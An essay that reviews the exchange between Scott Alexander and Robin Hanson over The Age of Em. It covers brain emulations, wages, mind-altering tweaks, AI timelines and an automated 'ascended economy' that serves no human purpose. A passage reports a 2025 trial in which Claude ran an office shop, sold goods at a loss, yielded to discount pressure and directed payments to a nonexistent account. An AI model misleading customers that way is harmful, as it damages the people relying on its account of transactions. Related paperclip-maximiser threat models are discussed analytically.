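# Scott Alexander's review of The Age of Em, "Ascended Economy?" and Robin Hanson's reply

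## The Age of Em scenario, and the dispute over whether AI would come first

*The Age of Em* is a book by Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, about a future economy in which software copies of human brains do nearly all the work. Hanson calls these copies ems, short for emulations. Each one simulates a particular person's brain faithfully enough to think and act as that person would. In May 2016 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, reviewed the book on his blog Slate Star Codex. He liked it very much but disagreed with much of it. He thought that artificial intelligence (AI) designed from scratch would probably arrive before anyone copied a brain. If ems did come first, he expected competition to strip them of most of what makes a human mind worth caring about.

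Alexander posted his review, *Book Review: Age of Em*, on 28 May 2016 and his follow-up, *Ascended Economy?*, on 30 May, according to the dates on GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading the forum LessWrong. Both appeared shortly before the book's official publication, which George Mason University's *Robin D. Hanson* page puts in June. In the follow-up, Alexander defended one idea from the review, an economy that has drifted out of human control, against readers who doubted it. Hanson answered the review in *Alexander on Age of Em* on his blog, Overcoming Bias. It is unclear whether he did so before or after the follow-up. Hanson quotes only the review, and Alexander never mentions Hanson's answer in the follow-up, so neither post should be read as a reply to the other. Hanson's round-up of his critics, *Age of Em Criticism*, came after the follow-up, since it discusses *Review of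 Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* by Anders Sandberg, a futurist and computational neuroscientist who already knew of Alexander's second post.

### From one scan to trillions of workers

In the scenario, a machine scans someone's brain in microscopic detail, and a computer simulates it neuron by neuron. If the simulation turns inputs into outputs exactly as the brain did, the person is running on a computer. Nobody has to understand how thought works to do this, just as someone can photocopy a page without knowing the language. Hanson guesses that the scanning, neuroscience and hardware will be good enough in roughly a century.

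An em needs no food, catches no diseases, and can live in a virtual penthouse or operate a robot body. Because an em is a file, it can also be copied, and this upends the economy. Alexander imagines Google filling a thousand programming vacancies by finding one very smart, very hard-working programmer and copying her a thousand times. Every other employer can do the same, so wages can fall a long way. As long as an em earns more than the rent on its hardware, someone can profit by running another copy, and each extra copy lowers wages a little further. Wages stop falling near subsistence, which for an em is just enough to pay for the computer it runs on. Most of the population would be copies of a few exceptional humans, living near subsistence.

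Peter McCluskey, a private investor who reviewed the book in Bayesian Investor's *Book review*, asked whether Hanson's near-subsistence wages would be 50% above subsistence or 1%. An unsigned comment under the review, evidently Hanson's, guesses that 10% is typical. Other reviewers doubted that pay would fall nearly that low. Neerav Kingsland, an education reformer, suggested that copying oneself might become taboo. The economist Peter St Onge argued that ems are so cheap to run that their labour would always be worth more than their upkeep. Hanson replied to both that taboos against having children did not stop an extra worker's output from being very low through most of pre-industrial history. That answers Kingsland. St Onge's argument has a different weakness, which is that cheap hardware encourages people to make more copies, and if hardware runs short, its rent rises to meet the wage.

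Copying also lets employers keep ems rested without losing working time. In Alexander's example, a hospital saves a copy of a surgeon em after one good night's sleep. It runs the copy until it tires, deletes it and starts again from the saved version, so the surgeon never has to sleep again. In another arrangement, a "trunk" em takes a holiday every day, and each morning the company makes a thousand copies of it, works them for twenty-four hours and deletes them. Every copy remembers a life of constant leisure, even though 99.9% of the workforce is at work. Hanson uses the word "spur" for a copy that is made for one short task and then ended or retired.

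Speed is adjustable too. With enough hardware an em could live a subjective century in a calendar week, and with very little it could stretch a subjective week over a century. Slowness turns out to be a pension plan. Say it costs $100 to run an em at normal speed for a year, and the em has saved only $10. At a thousandth of normal speed it needs a thousandth of the computer, which costs $0.10 a year. A bond paying 1% on $10 yields $0.10 a year. The interest covers the rent, the savings stay whole, and the em can go on indefinitely. Put generally, the fastest speed an em can afford for ever, as a fraction f of normal speed, is

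f = rS / C

where S is its savings, r the yearly return and C the yearly cost of running at full speed. Here that is 0.01 × 10 / 100, or one thousandth. The catch is that the retiree lives through one week in about nineteen calendar years (Alexander rounds to twenty), while much faster minds run the world that its computer sits in. Alexander expects some of them to have a war and bomb the data centre a couple of subjective minutes into the retirement.

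Today's economy doubles about every fifteen years, and a shortage of skilled labour partly holds it back. If ems removed that limit, the next constraint would be machinery, so Hanson asks how long a present-day machine shop needs to make machines equal in quantity, quality and value to its own. He estimates one to three months. With further innovation, he thinks the em economy might double every year, month, week or even day. At one doubling a month, output would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, and a single em would become a trillion in forty months.

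Hanson's friend and fellow economist Bryan Caplan objected on Econlib (2016) that monthly doubling is an extraordinary claim and that Hanson lacks the extraordinary evidence it requires. The machine-shop figure is some evidence, since it gives a rough idea of how fast machinery could multiply if labour were free. But it covers only machines that make machines, and an em economy would also have to double its mines, power stations and chip plants. In another Econlib post, Caplan granted one supporting argument, that a more competitive economy would replace inefficient arrangements faster. This is a reason to expect quicker growth, but it doesn't imply a particular doubling time.

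Ordinary humans are too slow to compete for any of this work, but they prosper because their savings from before the transition can grow as fast as the economy, which is much faster than the em retiree's 1% bond. They will keep this wealth only if the law continues to protect it. Hanson hopes that rich ems will refuse to support confiscation for fear of being next, and that slow em retirees, whose interests resemble those of humans, will vote the same way.

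Humans would not have long to enjoy it, though, because Hanson expects the whole era to last one or two calendar years. To an em running a thousand times faster than a human, that is one or two millennia, long enough for a civilisation to wreck itself, invent superintelligent AI or change into something nobody can forecast. Alexander's thrifty retiree would experience less than eighteen hours of it.

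### How far to trust a forecast this detailed

Hanson takes patterns that researchers have measured in living people and applies them to ems, reasoning that ems are people. In one example from Alexander's review, mental fatigue lowers performance by about 0.1% for each minute of work, and rest restores it at about 1% a minute, so a worker needs to spend roughly a tenth of the day on breaks, spaced an hour or two apart. Hanson concludes that em employers will design many tasks to take about an hour, and that many spurs will exist for about that long. He applies the same method to pipes, cities, romance and the swear words of the far future.

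Hanson wrote about ems because their world is easier to analyse. According to Sandberg, Hanson had argued in an earlier paper that one can say very little about a world with AI designed from scratch, whereas neuroscience and economics limit what an em world could be like. Sandberg calls the em scenario a small gap in the mist covering the future. That is a fair reason to study the scenario, but it doesn't make the scenario more likely to happen.

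Hanson rates the chance of his exact scenario at much less than one in a thousand. He expects the analysis to usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and at least 10% overall. If the book were worthless whenever the assumptions failed, these figures would imply about a one-in-three chance that they hold. If the book has some value even when they fail, the chance could be lower. McCluskey thought the scenario's chance was much less than even, which does not contradict Hanson, who never claimed that ems were a safe bet.

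Alexander accepted that the stated numbers were modest, but the detail bothered him, as did the track record Hanson offered to support it. Most of the successful predictions Hanson cites were made ten to thirty years ahead and concerned simple quantities, such as a population or the price of a battery. The only comparable attempt to predict a whole society was a 1900 article in which the engineer John Watkins described life a century later. Hanson says Watkins did a good job. Alexander went through the article's 28 predictions and found only eight even somewhat correct. Watkins correctly predicted cameras that send pictures across the world instantly, but he also predicted strawberries the size of apples, the extermination of all insects, and an English alphabet without C, X or Q.

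Eight out of 28 is 29%, almost exactly Hanson's 30%, though one is a share of predictions and the other a share of situations. Alexander's better point is that Watkins did well when he predicted technology just beyond that of his day, but badly when he assumed that society would become more efficient, as with the surplus letters. Hanson assumes much the same about society. His ems compete fiercely and therefore converge on efficient institutions, including prediction markets, which pool information and which Hanson has promoted for decades.

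### Ems or AI first

The scenario depends on ems arriving before human-level AI, which McCluskey singled out as one of Hanson's shakiest assumptions. Ems would have to live through many subjective centuries before anyone builds a mind from scratch. At em speeds, those centuries fit into a year or two of calendar time, so a short lead would be enough.

Hanson knew that surveyed AI researchers generally expected human-level AI in less than fifty years, well before his own date for ems. He relied instead on informally asking experienced people in the field how much of the progress needed to reach human ability they had seen in their own specialty over the past twenty years. They typically said 5 to 10%. Hanson extrapolated from these answers, and Alexander reports the result as at least 400 years to reach human-level AI.

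If twenty years cover 5% to 10% of the distance, the whole distance takes 200 to 400 years, of which 180 to 380 remain. "At least 400" is therefore the top of the range rather than the minimum, so either Alexander kept only the larger number or Hanson had another reason to expect delay. The order of arrival is the same either way, since even 180 years is longer than a century.

Hanson's question has some merit. People remember their own field's past better than they foresee the future of all fields together, and specialists who write about the coming of AI may be the ones most excited by it. But researchers can't say they have come 5% of the way without knowing the total distance, which is what is in dispute.

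Alexander accused Hanson of a double standard. Hanson rejected surveys of hundreds of AI researchers as possibly biased, but as far as Alexander could tell, he consulted no neuroscientists for his own estimate of a century or so for ems. He cited a few hopeful articles by futurists. Alexander called this an extreme case of "isolated demands for rigor", which means applying a strict standard to one side of a question but not the other.

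Alexander also disputed the assumption that AI progress would continue at a steady pace. He argued that a richer future will spend more on AI research and have better tools for it, so progress should speed up. Hanson replied that extra research funding usually produces a much less than proportionate increase in progress, and cited a 2011 study by Alston and colleagues. Alexander looked up the study and found that it relates crop yields to government spending on agricultural research. It does not cover computing or private funding, which he says usually has a much larger effect. He then overstated Hanson's position by treating it as a claim that the amount of research makes no difference.

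Yet Hanson's position is weak even when stated fairly. Suppose that funding doubles every fifteen years, along with the economy, and that progress rises only with the square root of funding. Quadrupling the money then doubles the pace, so the pace doubles every thirty years. If the last twenty years covered 5% of the distance to human-level AI, the rest would take about 90 more years. If they covered 10%, it would take about 63. Both fall within the century that Hanson allows for ems. For ems to come first, returns on research would have to be weaker still, or funding would have to stall, and a study of crops can't establish either.

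Brain emulation had made little progress by 2016. The natural first target is the nematode, a tiny worm with about 300 neurons. The leading project, OpenWorm, said it was reluctant to claim much resemblance between its simulation and a living worm. A $1.3 billion attempt to simulate a small piece of rat brain had famously failed, partly for political reasons. Nobody knew how much small molecules or glial cells, the brain's non-neuronal cells, affected how the brain works. Alexander also thought historical precedent weighed against copying biology. Engineers built cars using the physics of combustion rather than by imitating muscle, and the Wright brothers' aeroplane did not flap its wings.

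The physicist Richard Jones raised a deeper version of this worry, which Hanson quotes in *Age of Em Criticism*. We can copy what a computer does without simulating its electrons because engineers kept its logic separate from its physics. Evolution had no reason to build brains that way, so Jones expects that an emulation would have to model the brain's development down to the molecules. Hanson replied that brain scientists do see familiar design principles at work in brains. He may be right, but that doesn't settle how fine the scan has to be, and the cost and date of the first em depend on it. Sandberg, who has worked on the question and thinks there is a fairly strong case for emulation, still found that Hanson had spent too little effort making it.

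Hanson also played down AI because he did not believe that one research group's program would quickly rewrite itself into a superintelligence, an idea he compares in the book to a comic-book plot. Alexander was a little offended, and could not see why this was any stranger than civilisation passing from humans to ems in a year or two. In *Ascended Economy?* he repeated that he expected superintelligence to take off while still in the laboratory, before an economy could form around it.

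In his Overcoming Bias reply, Hanson presents himself as an expert on what would happen if cheap ems were the next great change, and treats the likelihood of that change as one of several side topics on which he claims less expertise. Separating the two questions is reasonable, and it leaves Alexander's objections about whether AI would come first unanswered.

Ten years on, the AI half of Hanson's forecast looks bad. At the pace his experts reported, AI should have covered between 2.5 and 5% of the distance to human ability from 2016 to 2026. In that decade, AI systems built without brain scans learned to converse on almost any subject, write working software and prove new theorems. Nobody has emulated a human brain. Hanson's forecast of about a century isn't refuted, since it has ninety years left, but for ems to come first, AI would now have to stall for most of that time. In a later post,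 which *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes, Hanson still expects the economy to begin doubling every few months or faster sometime in the next few centuries.

Much of the economics in The Age of Em would also apply to AI. Sandberg pointed out in his review that the argument for very fast growth works for any worker that can be copied like capital, whether it began as a brain scan or as a program. The argument that wages would fall also applies, because if an AI can do a job, its owner can run another copy for the price of the hardware. Hanson's inferences from ems being human don't carry over, including the hourly break and the copy that remembers its holiday.

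## The em worker altered to do nothing but work

Alexander's main moral objection to the em world starts from something Hanson himself expects. Nobody in the scenario understands brains well enough to redesign one, but people do find small changes that make ems better workers. Hanson calls these mind tweaks, and many of them would act like psychiatric drugs. Alexander compares them to changing the background colour of a web page, which people can usually manage with enough prodding even if they couldn't write the page themselves. In Part IV of his review on Slate Star Codex he works out what employers would do with such tweaks. The argument runs roughly as follows:

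1. Employers in a competitive em economy adopt any tweak that gets more work out of an em.
2. Suppressing sexual desire, giving ems stimulants and controlling their feelings of reward all do this.
3. Refusing protects nobody, because employers can copy the few people who agree.
4. Most workers therefore end up as ems that think only about the task in front of them.
5. Such a worker hardly differs from a machine, so little of what makes a person valuable is left.

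Hanson himself proposed suppressing ems' sexuality. Sex takes time and attention, ems don't need it to reproduce, and he thinks many of the most productive ems might accept a tweak that works like castration, perhaps with an on-off switch. Alexander remarks that a high enough dose of Paxil, an antidepressant, already has this effect, and he expects ems to be altered this way about ten minutes into the em era.

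Stimulants such as Adderall help people concentrate, but they can be addictive and harm the body. An em has no body to harm, and its employer can reload a backup if the mind goes wrong. The employer could also limit the drug's effect to one part of the brain. Alexander borrows an example from a song by Zack Davis about an em that drafts contracts and starts wondering about philosophy at work. Alexander says the employer could raise this em's dose instead of deleting it.

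The most disturbing tweak is wireheading, which means directly stimulating a mind's reward system so that it feels rewarded whatever happens in the world. This takes expensive brain surgery in humans but would take a line of code in an em. An em that controls its own reward doesn't need leisure, but it also has no reason to work, so employers would be unlikely to copy it. An employer who controls the reward, however, can make an em love any job. Hanson doubts that slavery would be common among ems, partly because subsistence wages leave little profit in owning a worker. That reasoning doesn't rule out wireheading, because an employer who pays full wages still gains from the em's complete devotion.

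Most people's refusal would not stop any of this, because even if 99% found the tweaks horrifying, the other 1% would be more than seventy million people, some of them brilliant. One commenter on *Superintelligence 18*, a reading group's post about the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, added that poverty would be a major reason for ems to agree. An em facing starvation might accept experiments on its mind in return for little more than a promise not to leave it in abject pain.

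### Whether to defend present values

Hanson defends the em world by arguing that its residents would like it. He asks readers to consider an em's point of view before they reject that world. In an earlier passage, which *Superintelligence 18* quotes, he compares such readers to parents considering disowning a child. He says the parents should first study the child's life and ask whether the value the child betrayed was really central to them. Foragers despised farmers, and farmers despised industrial life, yet most of us are glad that neither could prevent what came next.

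Alexander has no patience with people who go further and approve in advance of any value drift. They reason that their ancestors would have hated secularism and racial equality, so they should welcome their descendants' values. He thinks they can say this only because they imagine descendants slightly more progressive than themselves. His example is a science-fiction story set in an otherwise ordinary future where rape is legal. Readers were furious with the author for even speculating about it.

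Alexander credits Hanson with describing a future that offends present values. But low crime, plenty of food and full employment are also features of *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a society that engineers its members to be content. Alexander admits that his values are provincial and arbitrary, and that a utilitarian would find it hard to fault a world of people who are happy to work eighteen hours a day. He still wants to defend his values because they are his.

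A reviewer in the Future of Life Institute's *Robin Hanson on The Age of Em* (2016) drew the opposite lesson from Huxley. Much of what Huxley warned about, such as mass consumerism and drugs for happiness, has become ordinary, and most people would still rather live now than in the 1930s. The reviewer expects attitudes to ems to shift in the same way. That may well happen, but it wouldn't show that the change was good. Em employers could choose whom to copy and adjust the copies until they approved of the arrangement, so their approval would be weak evidence that it was good. It would at least mean that the ems weren't miserable, which has some value.

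Hanson says that if people study their em descendants carefully and still want to disown them, he can't confidently call those people wrong.

### Hanson's case for the productive human

In his reply on Overcoming Bias, Hanson says that Alexander accepts nearly everything in the book's main focus and disagrees only about how likely the scenario is and how valuable its civilisation would be. This isn't quite right, because they also disagree about whether employers would drug their ems. That is a question about how the em economy would work, the subject on which Hanson claims expertise.

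Hanson says that Alexander's values lean towards those of foragers. As he explains in the book's *Introduction*, foragers shared food, resisted bosses and had time for music and art. Farming demanded harder and duller work, and he thinks that religion and pressure to conform pushed people into it. Industry then made people rich enough to ignore some of that pressure, and they drifted back towards leisure, variety and self-direction. Ems would be poor, so he expects them to care more about work, order and duty, as farmers did.

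This may explain why Alexander likes leisure, but it doesn't show that he is wrong to like it. One could equally say that farmers praised hard work because they were poor. In any case, Alexander had already called his own values arbitrary.

Hanson also found the complaint ironic, because Alexander wrote long essays while holding a demanding full-time job as a psychiatrist, and employers in an em economy would want many copies of him, more or less unaltered. Hanson adds that most of the people we admire are workaholics, and he can't believe that we would see no value in ems who work as hard. But his reply never mentions wireheading. We admire a workaholic scientist partly because she cares about her subject, while Alexander's wireheaded em cares about whatever its employer has chosen.

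Hanson's better argument is that human habits are useful. Breaks raise productivity, and the effect doesn't seem to depend much on motivation. A wandering mind notices problems and opportunities that a focused one would miss. People who focus only on their task often lose out to colleagues who build relationships and play office politics, and love and sex help people form and keep relationships. These traits evolved because they helped our ancestors compete, so he expects employers to repair and reuse them rather than remove them.

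The book's own fatigue figures, which imply about one minute's rest for every ten minutes worked, are a good test of the argument about breaks. An em that works for an hour ends it 6% below its best and needs six minutes to recover. An employer who allows the break pays for sixty-six minutes of computing and gets an hour's work. If the employer instead deletes the tired em and loads a rested copy, the same work takes only sixty minutes of computing. Breaks therefore add 10% to the computing cost, and copying avoids nearly all of that increase.

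An employer that deletes an em loses whatever the em learned. Hanson makes this point in a comment on Econlib (2016), where he says that workers in many jobs gradually learn useful things about their customers, tools and suppliers. But he also expects short-lived copies to do most em work, and in *The Age of Em* (2016) he estimates that they cut costs by a factor of two or three. The usefulness of breaks therefore does not guarantee that most em workers will get any. The rested copy is still a complete human mind, with all its old tastes and memories, and could still enjoy the leisure its employer does not provide.

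Office politics is a weaker example. A worker who wins the boss's favor may get promoted without producing anything extra, and an employer choosing which mind to copy cares about output. Hanson expects em firms to choose work arrangements in which employees spend less effort gaming evaluations. Love is a mixed case. Hanson expects ems to go on wanting sex and romance, and he thinks the most productive ems will tend to be married. But he also suggests that employers may revert a lovesick em to a version saved before it fell in love.

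### How much could employers change?

An unnamed commenter on Hanson's Overcoming Bias post gives a sharper version of Alexander's argument. Suppose someone modifies an em to do the same work with 10% less processing power. The commenter thinks that copies of this em would take over a whole industry, and that its designers could charge 5% of its wages as a licence fee.

The arithmetic works if wages are close to subsistence. Say an ordinary em costs $100 a year to run and earns $110. The modified em costs $90, and with the same 10% margin it would earn $99. At that wage the ordinary em can't pay for its hardware. The licence fee adds about $5 to the modified em's costs, which at about $95 are still lower than the ordinary em's. Ordinary ems could survive longer if wages were several times the cost of hardware, and Hanson allows for up to about four times, but the modified em would still be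 cheaper.

Another commenter answered that people would emulate whole brains because they didn't know how to build a mind from parts, so they would hardly know how to rebuild one. Hanson (2016) developed this point on a mailing list, in *Critical take on The Age of Em*. He asked the reader to imagine dozens of old financial programs that survive only as machine code, without the readable code that programmers wrote. Extracting a clean general-purpose program from them would be very hard, and he thought a brain would be no easier. His correspondent, Rafal Smigrodzki, replied that brains are modular, citing an implant with a few hundred electrodes that can already bypass the spinal cord and several brain structures and still move a limb. Hanson did not think this one example showed that brains are any more modular than most software.

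Hanson's comparison is a good reason to doubt that anyone could soon cut an em down to the parts that draft contracts, but not that employers could drug one. A drug can work even if nobody understands the brain it acts on, and suppressing desire, sharpening attention and stimulating reward don't require that understanding either. Hanson imagines about a thousand useful tweaks by the time wages approach subsistence. He expects them to weaken inclinations, such as those towards art, sex and parenting, much more often than they remove whole abilities.

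Employers might not need to alter ems. Bryan Caplan asked on Econlib why they wouldn't just copy the most "robot-like" humans, who work all the time and never complain. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that men in America, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850 and were still recognisably human. He added in *Caplan Audits Age of Em* that the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots, and asked Caplan to name some who are. This is the best evidence on Hanson's side, but it comes from jobs in which one person has to do everything, whereas an em firm could copy one inventive mind for the planning and many docile ones for the rest.

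The dispute is partly about timing. Hanson says only that he can't see thoughtless workers being the most productive in the early em era. He offers no long-term assurances and calls it reasonable to worry about what we would lose. But the early era could be short. Alexander points out that researchers could run randomised trials on thousands of copies of one em and restore any that died, so brain science might advance very quickly.

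### Would the altered em be conscious?

An em could do nothing but work and still be conscious. Alexander doesn't separate the question of whether an em does anything besides work from the question of whether it is conscious. He says a fully tweaked em would think and act no differently from the machines of an ascended economy, his name for an economy that no longer has any relation to human purposes. He then says he isn't sure what it would mean for such ems to be conscious, since they aren't doing anything interesting with their consciousness.

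This doesn't follow. A surgeon can think of nothing but the operation for hours and be conscious throughout. Someone on Adderall is conscious too, and an em on simulated Adderall is a simulation of a brain in that state. Alexander never denies in the review that ordinary ems are conscious, and nothing he describes would obviously make them unconscious. Perhaps he only means that a mind full of contract clauses has little worth experiencing. That is reasonable, but it is a judgement about how good the em's life is, not about whether the em is conscious.

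Two years earlier, in *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014), Alexander had treated the loss of everything but work separately from the loss of consciousness. He argued that fierce competition between minds that can edit themselves and each other would remove love, family, art and hobbies, because none of these is as productive as work. He then said that Bostrom went further by worrying that consciousness might disappear too. Bostrom imagined a society full of intricate technology and economic miracles in which nobody is conscious, and called it "a Disneyland with no children".

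Bostrom argues, as Alexander's review does not, that competition will favour unconscious minds if they can earn their wages more cheaply than conscious ones. But the argument holds only if a mind can lose consciousness and keep the skills that employers pay for, and nobody knows whether that is possible. When a reader on Econlib suggested keeping an em's intellect and removing its self-awareness, Hanson answered that we know of no part of the brain that could be removed to do this while the rest kept working. The reader replied that people who could emulate a brain would surely know much more about brains. Bostrom's worry therefore applies less to the first ems than to their heavily rebuilt successors, or to minds that never began as brains.

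### Would its life be good?

At the end of the review, Alexander says that one could, with some suppression of horror, write the whole outcome off as "morally neutral", because the workers would either have no conscious thought, and so be unable to suffer, or be stably wireheaded, and so content. Meanwhile, ordinary humans might live comfortably on their investments, in enclaves he compares to those of the Amish. He thinks this would be only slightly worse than a future with an AI whose goals match people's.

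He does not consider an em that is conscious and miserable. Stimulants can make someone attentive without making them happy, and an employer who controls an em's reward can also withhold it. Caplan (2016) expected something similar. Employers would run a few dozen copies of an em under life-or-death incentives to find out how well it could perform, then threaten every other copy with horrible pain if it did worse.

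Hanson had already answered an earlier version of this argument, in which Caplan asked why employers wouldn't use hunger, pain and the threat of death to motivate ems. Hanson said that threats of pain seem useful only for routine physical work, and he doubted that torture would make the most productive people more productive in the long run. Caplan replied on Econlib that the research behind this concerns workers who are free to quit, whereas Stalin's nuclear scientists couldn't quit and built a bomb quickly in fear of their lives. One weapons programme isn't much evidence, but Caplan is right that studies of free employees can't settle what would happen to ems who can't leave. Peter McCluskey raised a more practical problem in the comments under Caplan's forecast. A human owner who checked on the workers once a day would see a typical em about once every three years of its life, so em managers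 would have to supervise them, and those managers would probably sympathise with other ems.

Caplan's forecast is grimmer than Alexander's, yet he calls it a great outcome because he doesn't believe ems would be conscious. In his view, they would feel no more pain than paper in a shredder, while humans would become fabulously rich. In a later post, *Is It Really Conscious?*, he argues that acting conscious doesn't prove consciousness, since a duck call quacks and isn't a duck. That comparison fits a program that only imitates what people say better than it fits an em, which also reproduces the brain connections that make a person say it.

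In June 2016 Caplan asked Hanson on Econlib to rate the present Earth, the age of em, and an age of em that ends in human extinction within a year, on a scale from 0 for hell to 10 for paradise. Hanson took the questions to be about the value of the entire future. His answers, which Caplan also published on Econlib, were 2 for a future in which humans never build AI and eventually die out, 5 for one that reaches the em stage, and 4.9 if biological humans go extinct a year later. Caplan was appalled. Hanson protested that the whole future is worth so much that a loss of 0.1 is a huge harm. Still, on his scale the loss from human extinction is only a thirtieth of the gain from reaching the em stage.

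Hanson jokingly accused Caplan of believing that only creatures with plenty of eight-proton atoms (oxygen) can matter. The joke shows how much Hanson's own scores depend on ems being conscious. He had said that his book sets aside the question of em consciousness to study em society, and most of its forecasts about wages and cities don't depend on the answer. But if ems and whatever follows them feel nothing, reaching the em stage adds almost nothing to the value of the future, and the extinction of humanity takes nearly all of it away.

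In the chapter *Choices*, Hanson asks whether the em era would be good. He begins with a study of how people judge imagined futures, which found that they cared much less about pleasure or wealth than about whether future people would be warm, honest and caring. Hanson thinks that ems do well by this standard, and also by the number of creatures who find their lives worth living, because productive people tend to be happier. This may hold for ems with ordinary human minds, but it doesn't automatically apply to an em whose employer has altered it to work hard whether or not it feels well.

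Alexander does not appear to have answered Hanson in the comments under Hanson's reply. In *Ascended Economy?* he set aside the problem of the altered em by keeping most of Hanson's assumptions but dropping the idea that human-like ems would be an important part of the workforce.

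## The battery company and the economy without customers

"Ascended Economy?" is mostly about a company that makes batteries for electric cars. At first, everyone connected with it wants something besides profit. The scientist who invented the battery believes technology improves human life. The workers have families to support, the chief executive wants a very big yacht, and the shareholders are saving for retirement. The final customer is a suburban mother who buys a car to take her child to soccer practice.

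Then the company replaces the inventor with a genetic algorithm, a program that repeatedly varies a design and keeps the best versions. It replaces the workers with robots and the chief executive with a superintelligent business program. Alexander writes on Slate Star Codex that each of these decisions is good for profits. Only the shareholders and the mother still connect the company to anything people want, until an investment fund run by an algorithm takes over the shares and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials between other companies.

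Finally, the same thing happens throughout the economy. Automated banks lend to automated companies, which dig mines, lay railways and build robots for one another. The economy shows all the usual signs of growth, but Alexander calls it "utterly pointless". He compares it to a strategy game in which the player mines resources to build weapons, then uses the weapons to conquer territory with more resources to mine.

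Alexander had told this story two days earlier in his review, and he says he edited it slightly for clarity, but he also changed its substance. In the review, banks replaced the human shareholders, and by the last stage no humans were left because keeping them was inefficient. The follow-up leaves out the line about no humans being left. Its ending is much milder, since people who don't matter to the economy might still be alive and rich. Alexander also no longer calls the ascended economy the natural end of the economic system. Part of his evidence for that claim was that most consumers are already companies, governments and other organisations. But a steelworks buys coal because someone further down the supply chain wants a car, and Alexander makes much the same point against himself in the follow-up.

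Alexander took the idea from Nick Land, a British philosopher who writes about capitalism and technology. As Alexander reads him, Land expects the economy to acquire something like a will of its own, until growth is civilisation's only purpose. Land doesn't mind this, and Alexander thinks he confuses a maximally efficient economy with God. In the review, Alexander calls the idea "Nick Land's Ascended Economy" but warns that he may have misunderstood Land. In the follow-up, he says only that Land "inspired" it, because he doesn't want to attribute a misreading to Land or deny him credit.

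### Replacing the boss and the investors

Alexander says little about replacing factory workers, because machines have been doing that for a long time. To show how the boss and the investors could be replaced too, he points to Ethereum, a network of computers that keeps a shared record of payments and runs contracts written as code. The DAO (decentralised autonomous organisation) was an investment fund on Ethereum that had no managers, and its members voted on where the money went. Alexander admits that he knows little about Ethereum and wonders why anyone would want a democratic venture fund.

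One reader objected that Ethereum only automates contracts, such as a bet on an election that pays out automatically. Another, Kaj Sotala, replied with a 2014 post from Ethereum's blog, which describes software agents that hold money and make payments, and organisations whose bylaws are code. Alexander guessed that someone would combine a fund like The DAO with a program good at picking investments. Investors would send it money and, with luck, get more back a couple of years later, with no person involved in running it. Hedge fund managers take a large cut, so a fund without them would start with an advantage.

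The DAO collapsed within weeks. In June 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in its code and drained about a third of its money, roughly $50 million at the time. In July most of Ethereum's users switched to an altered version of the shared record that let investors recover their funds, while a minority kept the old one. So people could overrule an organisation made of code, though most of the network had to agree. The DAO was a weak test of Alexander's idea, because its members made the decisions and the code only carried them out.

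A 2025 trial came closer. Anthropic, an AI company, and Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI systems, let Anthropic's model Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to under $800. Claude sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, let customers talk it into discounts, and for a while told them to pay into an account that didn't exist. Models have improved a lot since then, so the loss is weak evidence of what an AI could do with a shop now. In any case, the trial automated only the chief executive's job, since the customers were still human staff and people still stocked the shelves.

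### The steel company and the robot company

A company run entirely by machines could still have human customers. To show how an economy might do without them, Alexander imagines two companies. One uses steel to make mining robots, and the other uses mining robots to make steel. Each will sell its product for money, or for the other company's product if the price is low enough. They could keep trading until they filled the universe with steel and robots, even if nobody else wanted either. Alexander doesn't claim to know whether a whole self-sufficient economy could fall into such a loop, but he writes, "I guess you only need one."

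A commenter called Doctor Mist was not convinced. "Numbers, or it didn't happen", he wrote, and compared the companies to islanders who supposedly live by taking in each other's washing. Alexander gave no numbers, but it is easy to make some up. Suppose a robot takes 10 tonnes of steel to build and mines 12 tonnes before it wears out. Ten robots then supply enough steel for twelve, and the number of robots after n generations is

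N = N₀ × (12 / 10)ⁿ

where N₀ is the number at the start. The stock grows by 20% a generation with no human buyer. After ten generations there are six times as many robots, and after a hundred there are about 83 million times as many. The islanders can't do this, because washing a shirt doesn't make another shirt, whereas the robots keep bringing in new material.

This calculation already allows for robots wearing out, which another reader, keranih, thought would make the loop fail. But it leaves out energy, computer chips and the factory. It also assumes that the ore never gets harder to reach, that the companies get it for free, and that they turn every spare tonne into more robots.

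*Mises Defeats the Robot Overlords* (2016), a reply from an economics blogger, disputes the assumption that the ore is free. If humans own the mines, robots can't make trillions of copies of themselves without human approval. In the example above, each robot mines only 2 tonnes more than it took to build. If the mine owners took those 2 tonnes, a sixth of the output, as royalties, the growth would stop completely and the loop would benefit the owners. This is a good answer wherever somebody owns the ore and the law protects that ownership. It helps less with an asteroid nobody owns, and the blogger attributes remaining problems of this kind to badly defined property rights.

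A reader called Leonard had a different objection. He suggested treating the two companies as one, so that their trade with each other drops out of the accounts. The combined company then earns money only from sales to outsiders. As it makes more steel and robots, their prices fall, and investors would earn more almost anywhere else. Matt M added that a company that only buys steel and builds mining robots isn't maximising profit anyway, since a good business program would change industries when something else paid better.

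I think Leonard and Matt M are right about companies that seek profit. The loop grows out of control only if somebody has programmed the companies' software to pile up steel or robots for their own sake, or to count trades between the companies as success. The danger then comes more from a badly written goal than from competition. Another commenter, RCF, asked whether a paperclip maximiser is "just a stable loop with one member". A paperclip maximiser is a hypothetical AI that is programmed to make paperclips and turns everything it can reach into them. If RCF is right, the example of the two companies adds little to that older worry except a more familiar setting.

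### Alexander's case against the loop

Alexander himself gives two reasons to think the economy would go on serving people. First, the earliest companies could sell only to humans. The next ones could sell to those companies, and so on, so every company serves some human demand, however indirectly. A rich person could pay for a loop that served nobody, but it is hard to see why anyone would want to. Second, people had to invest in the first company, so if companies own companies that own other companies, the chain should still end with human shareholders. He wasn't sure about the second reason, and added "is this right?" in brackets.

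He then looks for exceptions, such as a loop that might form by accident. Two pricing programs, apparently reacting to each other, once pushed the price of a book about fly genetics above $20 million. But changing a price uses almost no resources, while a loop of mines and factories uses many, which gives its owners a reason to notice.

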